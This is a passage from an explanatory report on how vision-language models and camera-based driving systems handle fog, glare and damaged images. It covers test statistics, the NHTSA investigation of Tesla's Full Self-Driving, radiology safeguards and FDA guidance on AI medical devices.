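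A system that fails at 1.5% of foggy junctions would fail about 150 times in 10,000, yet it would pass all 200 tests about one time in 20. Passing all 200 therefore puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 200 raises that limit to about 2.35%. When a system passes every test, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ the number of tests, so it takes about 3,000 tests to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

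The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but frames from the same drive share a street, a camera and the weather. The benchmark by Liao and colleagues has 5,689 frames for each kind of damage, but they come from 250 driving scenarios, about 23 frames each. If a planner had no collisions in 5,689 independent tests, its collision rate could be put below about 0.05%. But if the planner always passes or fails all the frames in a scenario together, there are effectively only 250 independent tests, and the limit rises to 1.2%.

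### Recorded frames and moving cars

Testing on a recording also doesn't show how errors build up, because the next frame comes from the human driver's car, whatever path the model planned.

A test on recorded driving can make a planner look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose damaged images make a planner steer half a degree too far to the right at 10 metres per second. After one second, the path is 9 centimetres off. In a recorded test, the next frame starts from the correct position again. On the road, the error could reach 87 centimetres after ten seconds, enough to put a car over the edge of its lane. But the car's next images would also show the drift, so a good planner might correct the error long before then.

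Question answering is even further removed from controlling a car. A model can identify a stopped lorry correctly but too late to brake, or change its answer ten times in a second and make the car jerk. A closed-loop test, in which each action determines the next image, would expose both problems. It would need to keep the fog or glare consistent from frame to frame and run the model at the speed it would reach on the car's computer.

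### A scan question and a hospital

Medical benchmarks leave out the people who handle a scan before and after the model reads it. A radiographer can check the image while the patient is still there and retake it if needed. A radiologist can look at earlier scans, ask why the patient came, or order a different examination.

If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays are unreadable and the radiographer notices and repeats 40 of them, ten unreadable images remain. If three of those ten patients have pneumonia and the model calls all ten normal, it misses three cases. The radiologist might catch two of them, in which case one patient goes home without treatment. On a benchmark made up of such images, the model would miss every case of pneumonia, but that result is a poor guide to how many patients it would harm.

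The safeguards might do less than this example suggests. The radiographer will mostly catch the obvious failures, so the images that get through will have subtler damage, which is also harder for models to detect. The radiologist may also be less careful after reading a fluent report that the lungs are clear. To measure the effect of the whole process, a hospital would have to compare readings with and without the model, and include the scans that staff normally repeat.

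### Tesla's warning system in fog and glare

The best-documented failures on the road concern Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which doesn't appear to be a VLM. In *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Teslarati reports that Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end neural network, rather than a system with separate perception, planning and control. Such a network drives from camera images and doesn't need to answer questions in text. It is unclear from this description whether FSD includes a language model. The crashes are therefore evidence about cameras and warnings rather than VLMs.

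The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies only on cameras and has a separate degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes reviewed, this system didn't detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

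Tesla began developing an update to this system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks some may be missing from the count.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek, this is historically the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months. The agency has not yet concluded that FSD is defective.

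NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from July, is a good list of what benchmarks leave out. It asks for:

- the time from when an obstruction to visibility first comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from then until it alerts the driver or disengages
- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
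- how often the degradation detector correctly and incorrectly reports poor visibility, and how often it misses it
- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust

The letter excludes conditions that the vehicle can counteract. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can light a dark road, and exposure settings can compensate for some bright light. A benchmark that darkens a daytime photograph or draws rain across it leaves out these remedies, so it may overstate the danger of those conditions.

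NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and what tradeoffs Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility. A less sensitive detector triggers less unnecessary braking, but it may also miss more real fog.

The nine crashes don't give a failure rate because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in fog or glare. The letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so those figures alone would not be enough to calculate risk weighted by driving conditions.

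Tesla's public statements don't provide the missing information. The letter cites a Tesla post saying that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether that claim is accurate. Tesla has also claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, but as of March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) told the agency in June that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

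In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to early users. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla doesn't say what it compared the new version with. Even if the overall rate did improve 25-fold, the improvement could have come entirely from driving in clear weather.

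### Language-based driving systems

Much less is public about driving systems that do use VLMs. Most end-to-end systems of this kind are closed commercial products, according to Liao and colleagues, so outsiders can't easily test how they handle damaged images or find out what safeguards they have.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 is a VLM that also plans a path. Mammen and colleagues tested it because of its "production-oriented design", but that doesn't mean it controls cars on public roads. It scored five points lower under glare when answering questions, and the loss could be larger or smaller when it plans a path.

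### What the FDA asks of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical devices that use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers such devices in general, so it is relevant to specialist networks, such as the tuberculosis detector Genki, and to medical devices built on VLMs. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the document recommends that makers document how they validated performance and managed risks, and explain the device's limitations in its labelling. For a device that reads scans, a useful label would state the image quality at which the maker measured its accuracy.

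These recommendations are not binding, and the document is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda lists the final version on its B-list of planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA has finalized its guidance on model updates that manufacturers plan in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). That guidance matters for robustness because an update that improves a model on clean scans could make it worse on blurred ones.

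A VLM that writes radiology reports is also generative AI, for which the FDA is considering a different approach. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the paper imposes no new requirements, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it had drawn more than 500 comments.

The paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that the FDA is considering whether devices for patients pose greater risks, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Patients can already show their scans to ChatGPT, a VLM, with no radiographer to retake a blurred photograph. This use illustrates the concern, whether or not the FDA would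 regulate it as a device.

The FDA is considering benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation as a route to approval. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the possible forms of confirmation, from tests on past patients' data to prospective studies. One of them, shadow deployment, runs the device in a hospital without letting its output affect care. This would be particularly useful for testing on damaged scans, because the hospital could give the model every image, including those that staff later repeat, and learn how often each fault occurs and what the model writes about it.

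The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of a device's output. Random sampling would be a poor way to find errors on damaged images. If 1% of scans are unreadable, a random sample of 200 reports will include about two based on such scans, so reviewers should deliberately select more of these reports.

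### Can the rest of the system make up for the model?

The case for treating these benchmark faults as disqualifying is that they give no warning. When a model describes lungs it never received, or stays confident when glare makes it wrong, nothing prompts a doctor or a car's safeguards to intervene. Such a model shouldn't read scans unsupervised, even if we don't know how often uploads fail. FSD isn't a VLM, but the investigation into it shows that a missing warning can matter on real roads even when a separate system is responsible for giving it.

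However, other parts of the system can provide the warning instead of the VLM. A few lines of code can detect a black frame or a missing file before the model runs. Lidar and radar can detect a vehicle that the camera has lost. A car may also use the VLM only to describe the scene while a separate planner controls the car. A hospital can require a radiographer to approve each scan before it goes to the model. In a system with such checks, a model's answers to black images would hardly matter.

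This reply works well for blank and missing images, where the VLMs' failures are most striking. It is weaker for glare, fog and blur. Images with these corruptions can be bright and detailed but still unusable for answering a particular question, and most of them would pass a brightness check.

Extra layers also help less when the same cause defeats several of them. If a camera system and a second safeguard each miss 10% of hazards in bad weather, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same hazards. Two cameras facing the sun miss nearly the same hazards, while the failures of a camera and a radar should be closer to independent. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Developers who rely on redundancy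 therefore need to test all the layers together under the same corruption.

Human supervision is an uncertain safeguard too. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how drivers become less vigilant when automation usually works. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California. Its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. Some vehicles lack this safeguard altogether. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs without conventional steering wheels or pedals into commercial service in Austin in September. A passenger warned about fog in one of them can't take over the driving in the usual way.
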